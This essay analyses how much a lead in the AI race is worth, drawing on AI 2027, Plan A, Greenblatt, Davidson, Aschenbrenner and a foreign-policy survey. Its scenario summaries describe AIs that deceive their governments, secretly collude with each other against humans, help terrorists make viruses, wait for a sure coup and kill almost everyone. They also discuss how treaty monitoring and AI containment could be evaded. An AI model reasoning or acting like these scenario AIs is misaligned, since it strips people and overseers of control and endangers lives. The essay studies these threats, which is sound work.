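Without the merger, which gave OpenBrain two and a half times as many chips, the slowdown would probably have failed. If the work from November to January depended entirely on chips, it would have taken five months instead of two, and Safer-2 would have arrived in April. In the race ending, OpenBrain goes from its October level to superintelligence in two months. DeepCent would need about three, so it could also have superintelligence by April, unless American sabotage delayed it. If only half of the work depended on chips, OpenBrain would have Safer-2 in mid-February, still six weeks later than in the scenario.

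The ending also assumes that three months are enough to solve alignment. If it had taken six, DeepCent might have reached superintelligence first, even with the merger. The writers chose this ending because they thought it was the most likely way for humans to stay in control after the vote. They don't recommend it as a plan, but they do think the committee was right to slow down.

OpenBrain's pause also does little to make the Chinese AI safe. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same problem as Agent-4, but it has no lead to give up. It adopts an alignment method that seems good to everyone involved and doesn't slow the company down much.

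### Years or months

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a two-month lead leaves no room for safety, while a two-year lead would be enough to deal with the problems around superintelligence. He thought the leader might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or devote a large part of its computing power to alignment research.

A six-month stop would leave a leader with a two-year lead at least 18 months ahead. A leader with a two-month lead would end up about four months behind an equally fast follower, or two months behind one that works at two-thirds of its pace. A six-month lead would be enough to keep the leader from falling behind during the stop. Aschenbrenner wants a longer one because he expects the United States to use the remaining lead to make other countries accept its safety rules.

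In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), who later helped write *Plan A*, sorts plans by how much time they allow for safety work. The paper starts with the plan that needs the most political will.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
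| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that otherwise does little | No lead to spend |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under a fifth plan, E, which assumes even less will than D. Lead time doesn't explain the whole difference, because a government willing to negotiate a ten-year slowdown would probably also be more careful in other ways.

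The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a Plan C scenario with the shortest lead on Greenblatt's scale, and it succeeds only because the government uses the tools of Plan B. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months over China would make Plan B possible. In late 2026, however, even Plan C looked out of reach, because Anthropic and OpenAI were level on public measures. Neither could count on a two-month lead unless it had a much better model in-house. China was four to nine months behind, which would leave time for a pause only if the American companies stopped together.

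### Do leaders spend their leads?

A lead gives a company time to be cautious, but the company still has to choose to use it that way. A pause that prevents a disaster benefits the whole world, but most of the burden falls on the company that pauses, which loses sales and perhaps its lead. Its managers may also believe, as OpenBrain's do, that a less responsible rival would take over.

Companies have so far given little sign that they would stop. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to halt development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it dropped that binding commitment and left the decision to its own discretion, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). Anthropic may still choose to stop, but a binding promise is most useful when competition makes stopping difficult, because a discretionary one is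 easier to abandon.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, which shows that a leading company will sometimes give up revenue for caution. But it doesn't show that a company will give up part of its lead, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

In July, more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026). This is what one would expect if they thought no company could slow down safely on its own.

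All this evidence comes from a time when the leaders were close together, so it can't show what a company two years ahead would do. The race ending of *AI 2027* gives one reason for pessimism. A project that expects to win soon has less to gain from a deal, and its AI is better at persuading people that nothing is wrong.

### Giving up the lead on purpose

In *Plan A*, the United States stops trying to stay ahead. Under its 2029 deal with China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

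Kokotajlo and colleagues think America gives up little safety this way, because they expect any lead to be short and don't expect the leader to slow down alone. They also think a long lead is dangerous in itself. Even if a company solved alignment, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. Having several companies in several countries at the same level would prevent that.

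Equality should also make China more willing to agree. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that Chinese leaders would share many American worries about AI and would prefer an enforced tie to a race they are losing. Public research reassures both sides, since each can see what the other is working on.

The plan works in three steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each chip to a licensed customer.
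2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The team estimates that they can find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, called whitesites, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing.

A ceiling then limits the capability of any AI that anyone trains, and both countries raise it at the same rate. AI advances quickly in the early 2030s, then pauses in the middle of the decade at about the level of the greatest human experts. Billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment and on problems such as disease. They don't have to be fully trustworthy, because they work in guarded data centers, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do, and the network connections are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades.

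The treaty gives researchers about ten years, 40 times as long as the three months OpenBrain loses by slowing down. No project has to give up any of its lead to get those years, as long as its rivals really stop too.

### Hidden chips

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because a country could secretly restart its project and win within months. He argued that arms control in the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a small violation couldn't give either one a decisive advantage. He considered a ban on superintelligence closer to complete nuclear disarmament, where the first country to cheat would gain such an advantage.

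*Plan A* tries to make cheating too slow to be worthwhile. Alexander reports the team's estimate that a country using the missing 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 percent would have been around 16,000. The largest American cloud companies owned about 14 million, of which 1.5 percent is 210,000. If both countries can hide the same fraction, China has more reason to worry about a secret American project than the United States has to worry about a secret Chinese one. Both countries' chip totals will be much larger by 2029.

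The secret project could use the published research without having to spy, but it would be competing with legal AIs that keep improving. It would have more to gain under a complete ban, because its AI might then be the best in the world.

The estimate of more than a decade is therefore crucial, but far from certain. A day after *Plan A* came out, Larsen listed further research for the AI Futures Project and wrote that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and were still very unsure. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarized, Kokotajlo argued that such projects couldn't keep pace with the legal ones.

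Monitoring known companies looks easier. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could get permission to search these records for forbidden work, using AIs to read them. This would probably catch a company that breaks the rules in the course of its normal business. A government that set out to cheat would keep the forbidden work out of the logs, so inspectors would also need independent measurements of what the chips are doing. Alexander expects the measurement technology to take one or two years to prepare.

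The more serious problem may be a lack of time to develop the monitoring technology. In the story, the countries make their deal a year before superintelligence would have arrived. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected AI to be able to replace a company's AI researchers in 2027, unless companies slowed down. If work on the monitoring technology began in December 2026, it would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. The two countries might have to start with human inspectors and logs, or switch chips off until they had something better.

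### If the deal breaks down

Alexander argues that the treaty can't last forever. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous AI that now needs a data center the size of a city might eventually need only a university's computers. At that point, nobody could verify a ban. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

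Tom Davidson thinks a breakdown of the deal would be worse than the original race. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The deal holds back AI software, but the world's computing power grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

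The head start needed to gain a given advantage would shrink in the same proportion. Anyone who broke the treaty in 2033 would need a head start of only about two and a half days to get as far ahead as OpenBrain is with two months. In 2040, two and a half hours would be enough. The violator could also immediately use every published algorithm that the treaty had banned as too dangerous.

The plan enforces the deal through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. If one side breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's data centers. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending an encrypted permission to continue. Under this arrangement, neither country can protect its AI project by burying it, as it could against the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence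 Strategy*.

Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a violation within hours, or that a country could destroy the data centers before the cheat copied its AI elsewhere. He worries most that the country might choose not to carry out its threat, because it would lose its own data centers too. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

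China would have an additional reason to hesitate before signing. In 2040 it has 20 percent of the world's computing power, and America has 35 percent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that the threat doesn't cover. America's stored chips have ten times the computing power of China's, the same ratio as before the deal. If the two countries destroyed everything else, China would go from just over half of America's computing power to a tenth of it, so the threat is more credible when America makes it.

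Davidson suggests having highly reliable AIs bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AIs control of a weapon while people are still working out whether to trust them. In *Plan A*, AIs don't get powers of that kind until about 2040.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. A breakdown of the treaty would then be less explosive, and governments could add chips later if needed. Starting with more chips is harder to reverse, because people would resist destroying valuable data centers. But software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and adding chips probably allows safer kinds of AI, such as large models whose reasoning people can read. Davidson leans toward starting with software but isn't sure.

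Davidson also objects that the plan makes China stronger. If the treaty failed without anyone destroying the data centers, China would resume the race with the same algorithms as America and a much smaller disadvantage in chips. He fears this could end in a global dictatorship. Even so, he thinks *Plan A* lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination, and he is sympathetic to it overall.

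Whether the plan is worth the risk of the treaty breaking down depends largely on how dangerous the race is without a treaty. If that race were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race after a breakdown could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10 percent and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion anyway, the plan might create the disaster it is meant to avoid. Kokotajlo and his coauthors predicted extinction or an irreversible concentration of power if the race continues, so given their prediction, they have good reason to accept the risk of a breakdown.

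### Would governments agree?

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives *Plan A* a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening and estimates about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if it does. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but *Plan A* requires far more than political interest.

Tóth Csaba, a reader who replied to the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, thinks the treaty depends on politicians accepting that AI and relations with China are one problem, but he expects most to treat the two separately. He also asks why a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would leave AI in private hands, when taking over unpopular companies would be simpler and might win votes.

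His second objection may matter less than it seems, because inspectors could monitor state-owned data centers too. But nationalization would put all of America's AI under one authority, and the plan relies on many competing companies to keep power from concentrating.

### Limits agreed by companies

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement among AI labs that would be much smaller than a treaty. The labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

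If the leader reaches a shared limit two months before the next company and can't show that its safeguards are adequate, it loses its lead while it waits. A company that can show this can move on immediately, so the agreement would reward being ahead in safety. November was a good time to propose a limit because Anthropic and OpenAI were about level, so neither would have had to give up much of a lead.

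OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Replying for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity is incomplete and easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without improving its score, so companies could obey the limit and keep racing.

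That seems a serious flaw in the measure, though not in the idea of a limit. A company that wanted to look less capable could also leave text like the test material out of its training data. Limits based on how much an AI speeds up research would track the danger more closely, but METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks and relied on information that the company wouldn't publish.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes limits on the research itself. Its version of "pacing" involves identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This approach wouldn't require ranking every model on one scale.

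If either kind of limit applied only to American companies, the country's lead over China would shrink while they all waited at the limit. With Chinese labs seven months behind and moving as fast as the Americans had, the wait could last about seven months before a Chinese company passed them.

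## What a lead is worth at the end

A leading project that doesn't use its lead to proceed more cautiously can try to use it to gain power over everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how that might happen in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to dominate the world.

Bostrom expected the front-runner to gain such an advantage if takeoff is short compared with the usual lag between projects:

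*the leader finishes alone if length of takeoff < lag*

If the takeoff is shorter than the next project's lag, the leader has superintelligence before that project's takeoff begins. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff lasts nine months and DeepCent is only two or three months behind, so this condition is not met.

The table shows what share of its takeoff time a follower has completed when the leader finishes, assuming both takeoffs last equally long.

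| Lag | 9-month takeoff (*AI 2027*) | 1 year (Kokotajlo's median) | 2 years (Lifland's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 78% | 83% | 92% |
| 3 months | 67% | 75% | 88% |
| 7 months | 22% | 42% | 71% |
| 12 months | Not started | About to start | 50% |
| 24 months | Not started | Not started | About to start |

China lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, a gap too short for the leader to finish even the shortest of these takeoffs alone. The 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would be long enough unless takeoff is slow.

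The table understates the leader's margin because most of the progress comes at the end. The summary of AI 2027 gives superintelligence a progress multiplier of 2,000. When OpenBrain reaches that level, DeepCent, three months behind in the race ending, would be where OpenBrain was in September, with a multiplier of about 50.

*Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes his view that the leader may gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". He expected progress to accelerate once a project's AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do. Before that point, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, as Grace noted in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. Everyone else is therefore advancing about as fast.

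### Thirty years of technology

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could produce a decisive advantage. He imagined AI making the world change 10 to 100 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, with many projects contributing. He thought that since industrialization, a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. Germany's forces of 1939, for example, would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. With change 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project could take over in such a world.

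In his argument, the leading project stays ahead by using everyone's published ideas while hiding its own. He later found that he had mistakenly measured its advantage sometimes in secret ideas, which is a progress gap, and sometimes in time, which is a lead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. A project that makes only a tenth of its progress itself, and takes the rest from public research, will struggle to do that.

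The mistake matters less in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain makes most of its progress in-house. But its lead is only two or three months, so technology would have to advance extremely fast for that lead to equal 30 years of progress.

| Lead | Speedup needed to make it worth 30 years |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 30 times |
| 7 months | 51 times |
| 3 months | 120 times |
| 2 months | 180 times |

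OpenBrain's multiplier passes 180 in both endings, but it measures the speed of progress on AI algorithms, not on submarines or missile defenses. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI thinks in February 2028 that it could advance civilization by decades in a year or two if people deployed it aggressively. Even at 30 years of progress in one year, a two-month lead would be worth only five years of progress.

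Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher in Grace's reading group, agreed that very fast changes in AI would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought that a company that came to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. This last point matches the scenarios, in which American presidents take computing power away from several companies.

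### The Gulf War

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can decide a war. He points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. The American-led coalition had about as many troops as Iraq, or fewer, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours.

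| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | Over 3,000 |

He attributes the coalition's victory over Iraq to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Iraq could have understood all of this technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

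At a little over 10 times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years gives 20 to 30 years of technology, while a one-year lead gives only slightly more than 10. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, because the leading side would have superintelligence while its rival had AI at roughly human level. The leading side might then be able to shut down the rival's forces by hacking or threaten the rival's leaders with swarms of drones.

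The Gulf War is a convenient example for him because the coalition wanted only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It stopped once it had done so, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. The United States had even better technology when it invaded Iraq in 2003, but after defeating the Iraqi army it spent years fighting insurgents for control of the country.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But a first strike has to work almost perfectly. If a country has 600 warheads and an attack destroys 99 percent of them, six remain, and few leaders would knowingly accept the loss of six cities in order to win.

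From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a weapon that seemed decisive. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947, before the Soviets had atomic bombs, but the US government didn't do it. Alexander thinks a country with superintelligence would be more tempted to use its lead, because it might be able to replace a rival's government without bloodshed.

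Even the bomb might not have been enough. One member of the reading group argued that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it. He thought Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

### Three bargains

The AI 2027 team expects a race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". In all three of the AI Futures Project's race scenarios, it ends in a deal that the AIs negotiate.

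In *AI 2027*'s race ending, DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, is slightly superhuman by early 2028. It reasons that it would deceive the Americans if it were in the position of OpenBrain's Agent-5, and concludes that Agent-5 is doing so. The two AIs want different things but secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries give their AIs factories and arms.

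In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty. Under it, a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, is supposed to replace them both and care about the success of both countries, but it inherits the two AIs' goals instead. It waits until it is sure of winning, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI gives the President three options in February 2028. He can hold back and let China overtake the US, race until the US can crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4, and in July DeepCent-2 contacts it without China's knowledge. DeepCent-2 admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its cooperation.

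Safer-4 and America are stronger, so they get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. The two AIs write a public peace treaty as cover for this deal, and another Consensus-1 enforces both. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

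In the AI Futures Project's scenario of close rivals, the bargain favors the weaker side. In December 2027, America's Elara-3 is narrowly ahead. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, now called Deep-2, have influence over weapons in many countries and are helping terrorists make viruses. They would probably lose an all-out war, but they could kill a great many people first. Under the bargain, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

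| Ending | Share of the weaker AI or AIs | Outcome for China's government |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Part of the joint successor's goals | Dies with everyone else |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A smaller part of space | Gets a treaty that its own AI is willing to betray |
| Close rivals | 75 percent of space | Overthrown |

The follower's AI therefore gets a share every time, but China's leaders gain nothing lasting from keeping their project within a few months of the leader, because the AI isn't working for them. A three-month lead helps only a side whose AI is working for it, so OpenBrain's lead is just as worthless to Americans in the race ending.

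### Why the weaker AI gets a share

A stronger side will pay to avoid a war that it would probably win. Treat everything the two sides are competing for as 100 percent, and measure the damage of a war on the same scale:

*smallest share the leader should accept = its chance of winning − its losses from war*

Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of 20 percent of everything at stake by fighting. It should accept any deal that gives it at least 70 percent. The follower could get up to 30 percent, three times its 10 percent chance of winning.

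This helps explain the lopsided deal in the close-rivals scenario. In November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. If the United States would win the other 90 percent of the time, accepting a quarter of space makes sense only if Americans consider the war at least as bad as losing 65 percent of everything. That may be reasonable, since the war could involve engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. Elara-3 is also cautious on people's behalf and would rather have a certain quarter than risk getting nothing. A quarter of the universe is still more than humanity could use for a very long time.

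The two hostile AIs are less cautious because they expect America to leave them behind if they do nothing, and because they value the whole universe so highly that they will risk destruction for it. In Steven's scenario, the side that minds a war less therefore gains an advantage. A leader that cared as little about casualties as these AIs do would have kept much more for itself.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is very patient, which also makes it willing to share. It could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off. If it reached the stars a few years later, it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually have, whereas it could lose everything in a failed attack. The same reasoning applies to DeepCent-2, which could also be an obstacle, so Agent-5 would rather give up some of its goals than fight.

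### Making the deal hold

A deal based on the current balance of power is hard to keep if one side is gaining quickly. In the close-rivals scenario, America has far more computing power, so Elara-3 would soon be able to defeat the other AIs and would then have no reason to honor its promise. Because Agent-4 and Deep-2 know this, they force a crisis in December instead of waiting.

They need something that will still bind the United States when it is stronger, and Consensus-1 is supposed to do that. All three AIs help to design it, and most of the world's AI chips eventually run it and nothing else. Those chips take nearly a year to make, and until they are ready, governments have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The leader has to stop its own AI research before anyone will believe its promise.

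The same bargain appears in all three endings, but they are not independent forecasts, because Steven took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without it, then one in which it protected the interests of many countries, and had problems with both. He doesn't know whether he lacked imagination or had found "some genuinely interesting feature of reality". He also thinks the treaty could plausibly break down and lead to world war, and he wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

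The deals also require AIs that can verify each other's designs and understand an agreement well enough to build it into a third AI. Steven's AIs are only fairly certain that they have done this. If they couldn't, the weaker side would have a strong reason to attack while it still had a chance.

The deal Aschenbrenner hopes for is between governments instead, and *Plan A* leaves nobody with a lead to cash in.

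### Factories are slower than research

A leader needs factories to turn new designs into an army. In *AI 2027*, the United States builds about a million cars a month, and converting a tenth of its car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028, a year after OpenBrain has superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, it is expected to reach that rate by the middle of 2028. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody has ever converted assembly lines that fast, but argues that superintelligent managers could do it by guiding every worker and calling every supplier.

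A follower three months behind has its own superintelligence long before the leader has finished its robot army, and can start building too. *AI 2027* estimates that a robot economy cut off from the human one would double in about a year. If both sides' robot economies started at the same size and doubled every year, a three-month head start would make the leader's only 19 percent bigger. China, which Aschenbrenner himself thinks can build faster than the United States, might make up for that with its existing industry. If the robot economies doubled every month instead, the leader's would be eight times as big.

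A short lead might be worth more in hacking, because hacking needs no new factories. But even at their most successful, OpenBrain's hackers only slow DeepCent by 40 percent. In the close-rivals scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are excellent at hacking but can't get into any country's nuclear command systems, so a follower that still controls its missiles can deter an attack.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much longer delay. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that powerful inventions change the world only as fast as people and organizations can adapt to them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, a lead of a few months will hardly matter, because the follower will have equally good AI before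 the leader's economy or army has made much use of its own.

The governments in *AI 2027* try to get around this by setting up special economic zones where AIs plan production and ordinary rules don't apply. An arms race would give a real government a reason to do the same. Generals seem less likely to rebuild their forces around a new kind of weapon in a year, although a frightened country might try. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for sudden attacks through existing computer networks, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt anything.

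RAND has built an economic model of when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. It tracks the gap between two economies in AI quality, intensity of AI use and hardware, and in some versions capital. This measures a lead better than comparing AI systems alone, because a country with slightly worse AI could gain more by using it more widely.

### Outgrowing everyone

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country with the best AI could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

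Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same share of the world economy. But once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, which make more output. Growth could then keep accelerating, with larger economies growing faster. Davidson uses this equation for an economy's output at time *t*, where *Y₀* is its output at the start and *k* is a constant:

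*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60 percent of the world's output and the other with 40. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share is 86 percent. When the larger bloc has grown 100-fold, its share is 98 percent.

The smaller bloc follows exactly the same curve as the larger one, a fixed time behind. DeepCent is in a similar position when its lag in calendar time stays the same while the gap in progress grows.

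A country has to start with more than half of world output for this to work, because other countries can trade with one another and grow as one larger economy. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose sharply during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

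Davidson's main worry is copying. Followers can take apart a robot, distill an AI they have bought access to, or hire people who know how something works. Much of the manufacturing would also take place outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. American AIs might, for instance, teach German workers to build robots in German factories. Stopping all this would mean banning profitable sales, which American companies and many voters would oppose. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it tried hard to prevent copying, but he doesn't know whether it would. He thinks a group of allies would most likely do it to authoritarian countries, by extending today's chip export controls.

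A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expected much less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start, which they put at "Years definitely, months maybe". That assumes other countries neither attack it nor cut off its trade, and they would have good reason to do both.

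Space could make a temporary advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the solar system would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. If it could take only its proportional share, going to space would lock in its existing dominance but not add to it. The AIs in the scenarios seem to value space too, since two of the three bargains divide it up.

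### What foreign policy experts expect

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a survey about what AI will look like in 2035. The respondents were more than 350 foreign policy leaders from around the world with knowledge of AI, security, law, governance or civil society. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how concentrated they thought the ability to build the most advanced AI would be, and how coherent the rules for it would be.

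Respondents were split on concentration. Forty-six percent expected only two or three countries, companies or other actors to be able to build the most advanced models, and 54 percent expected dozens. Most leaned clearly one way, with only 10 percent giving an answer between 40 and 60. They largely agreed that the rules would be fragmented. The average score for coherence was 32, and more than 80 percent gave a score below 50. They were also modest about their ability to predict so far ahead.

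Neither description covers a situation like that of late 2026, when three American companies led and a few Chinese ones were months behind. Both also describe who can build advanced AI, not who is ahead or what the leader can do with it. Even if dozens of projects could build such models in 2035, one might still be months ahead of the rest, which could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. So the 54 percent weren't predicting that nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

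The Council also asked which events would change people's answers.

| Event | Expected effect on who can build advanced AI | Respondents who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A government nationalizes a leading lab | Fewer actors | Over 60% |
| A serious AI accident | Fewer actors | Over 60% |
| The United States and China come into conflict | Fewer actors | 53% |
| Countries sign a binding treaty | Fewer actors | 43% |
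| A company releases a major open-source model | More actors | Over 65% |
| Countries in the Global South pool computing power | More actors | Over 65% |

The answers on nationalization fit the forced mergers in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, and the answers on open models fit what happens when Agent-4 publishes its weights. The answers on a treaty surprised Council on Foreign Relations staff, who suggested that people were thinking of Cold War agreements to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. *Plan A*'s treaty would have the opposite effect because it lets other companies catch up.
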